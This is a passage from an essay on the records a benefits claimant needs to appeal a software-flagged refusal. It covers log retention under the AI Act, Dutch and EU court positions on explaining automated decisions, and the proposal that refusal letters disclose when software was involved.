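| The score, the threshold and the version of the model on that day | why her claim went to a reviewer |
| What the reviewer saw and opened, whom he contacted, and how long he took | whether he looked for evidence beyond the flag |
| The reviewer's own reasons | whether they concern her or could apply to anyone |
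| Audit results for similar flags and for the office's reviewers | whether the agency knew that such refusals were often wrong |
| The signed approval of the threshold | who accepted the expected errors, and for what reason |

Agencies often do not keep such records long enough. The AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Davison waited about two years to win her appeal, and logs kept for only six months would have been deleted by then. A better rule would require agencies to keep the records until the last possible appeal has ended.

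Secrecy is a harder problem because an agency may have good reasons to hide its fraud rules. The Dutch data protection authority would require the agency to tell people why the software selected them, no later than when it announces the final decision. The authority accepts a more general explanation if the law allows this to protect fraud checks. It also considers a selection rule unusable if nobody can examine its criteria, as with the weights in a neural network, because the people selected could not challenge it effectively in court.

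In a February 2025 case about another credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian court followed that ruling in May 2025 and found that a credit agency had explained too little, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025). Benefits tribunals could likewise review thresholds privately, without publishing them.

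None of this helps a claimant who does not know that software was involved. The refusal letter would have to say so, and tell her how to request the records before her appeal deadline.
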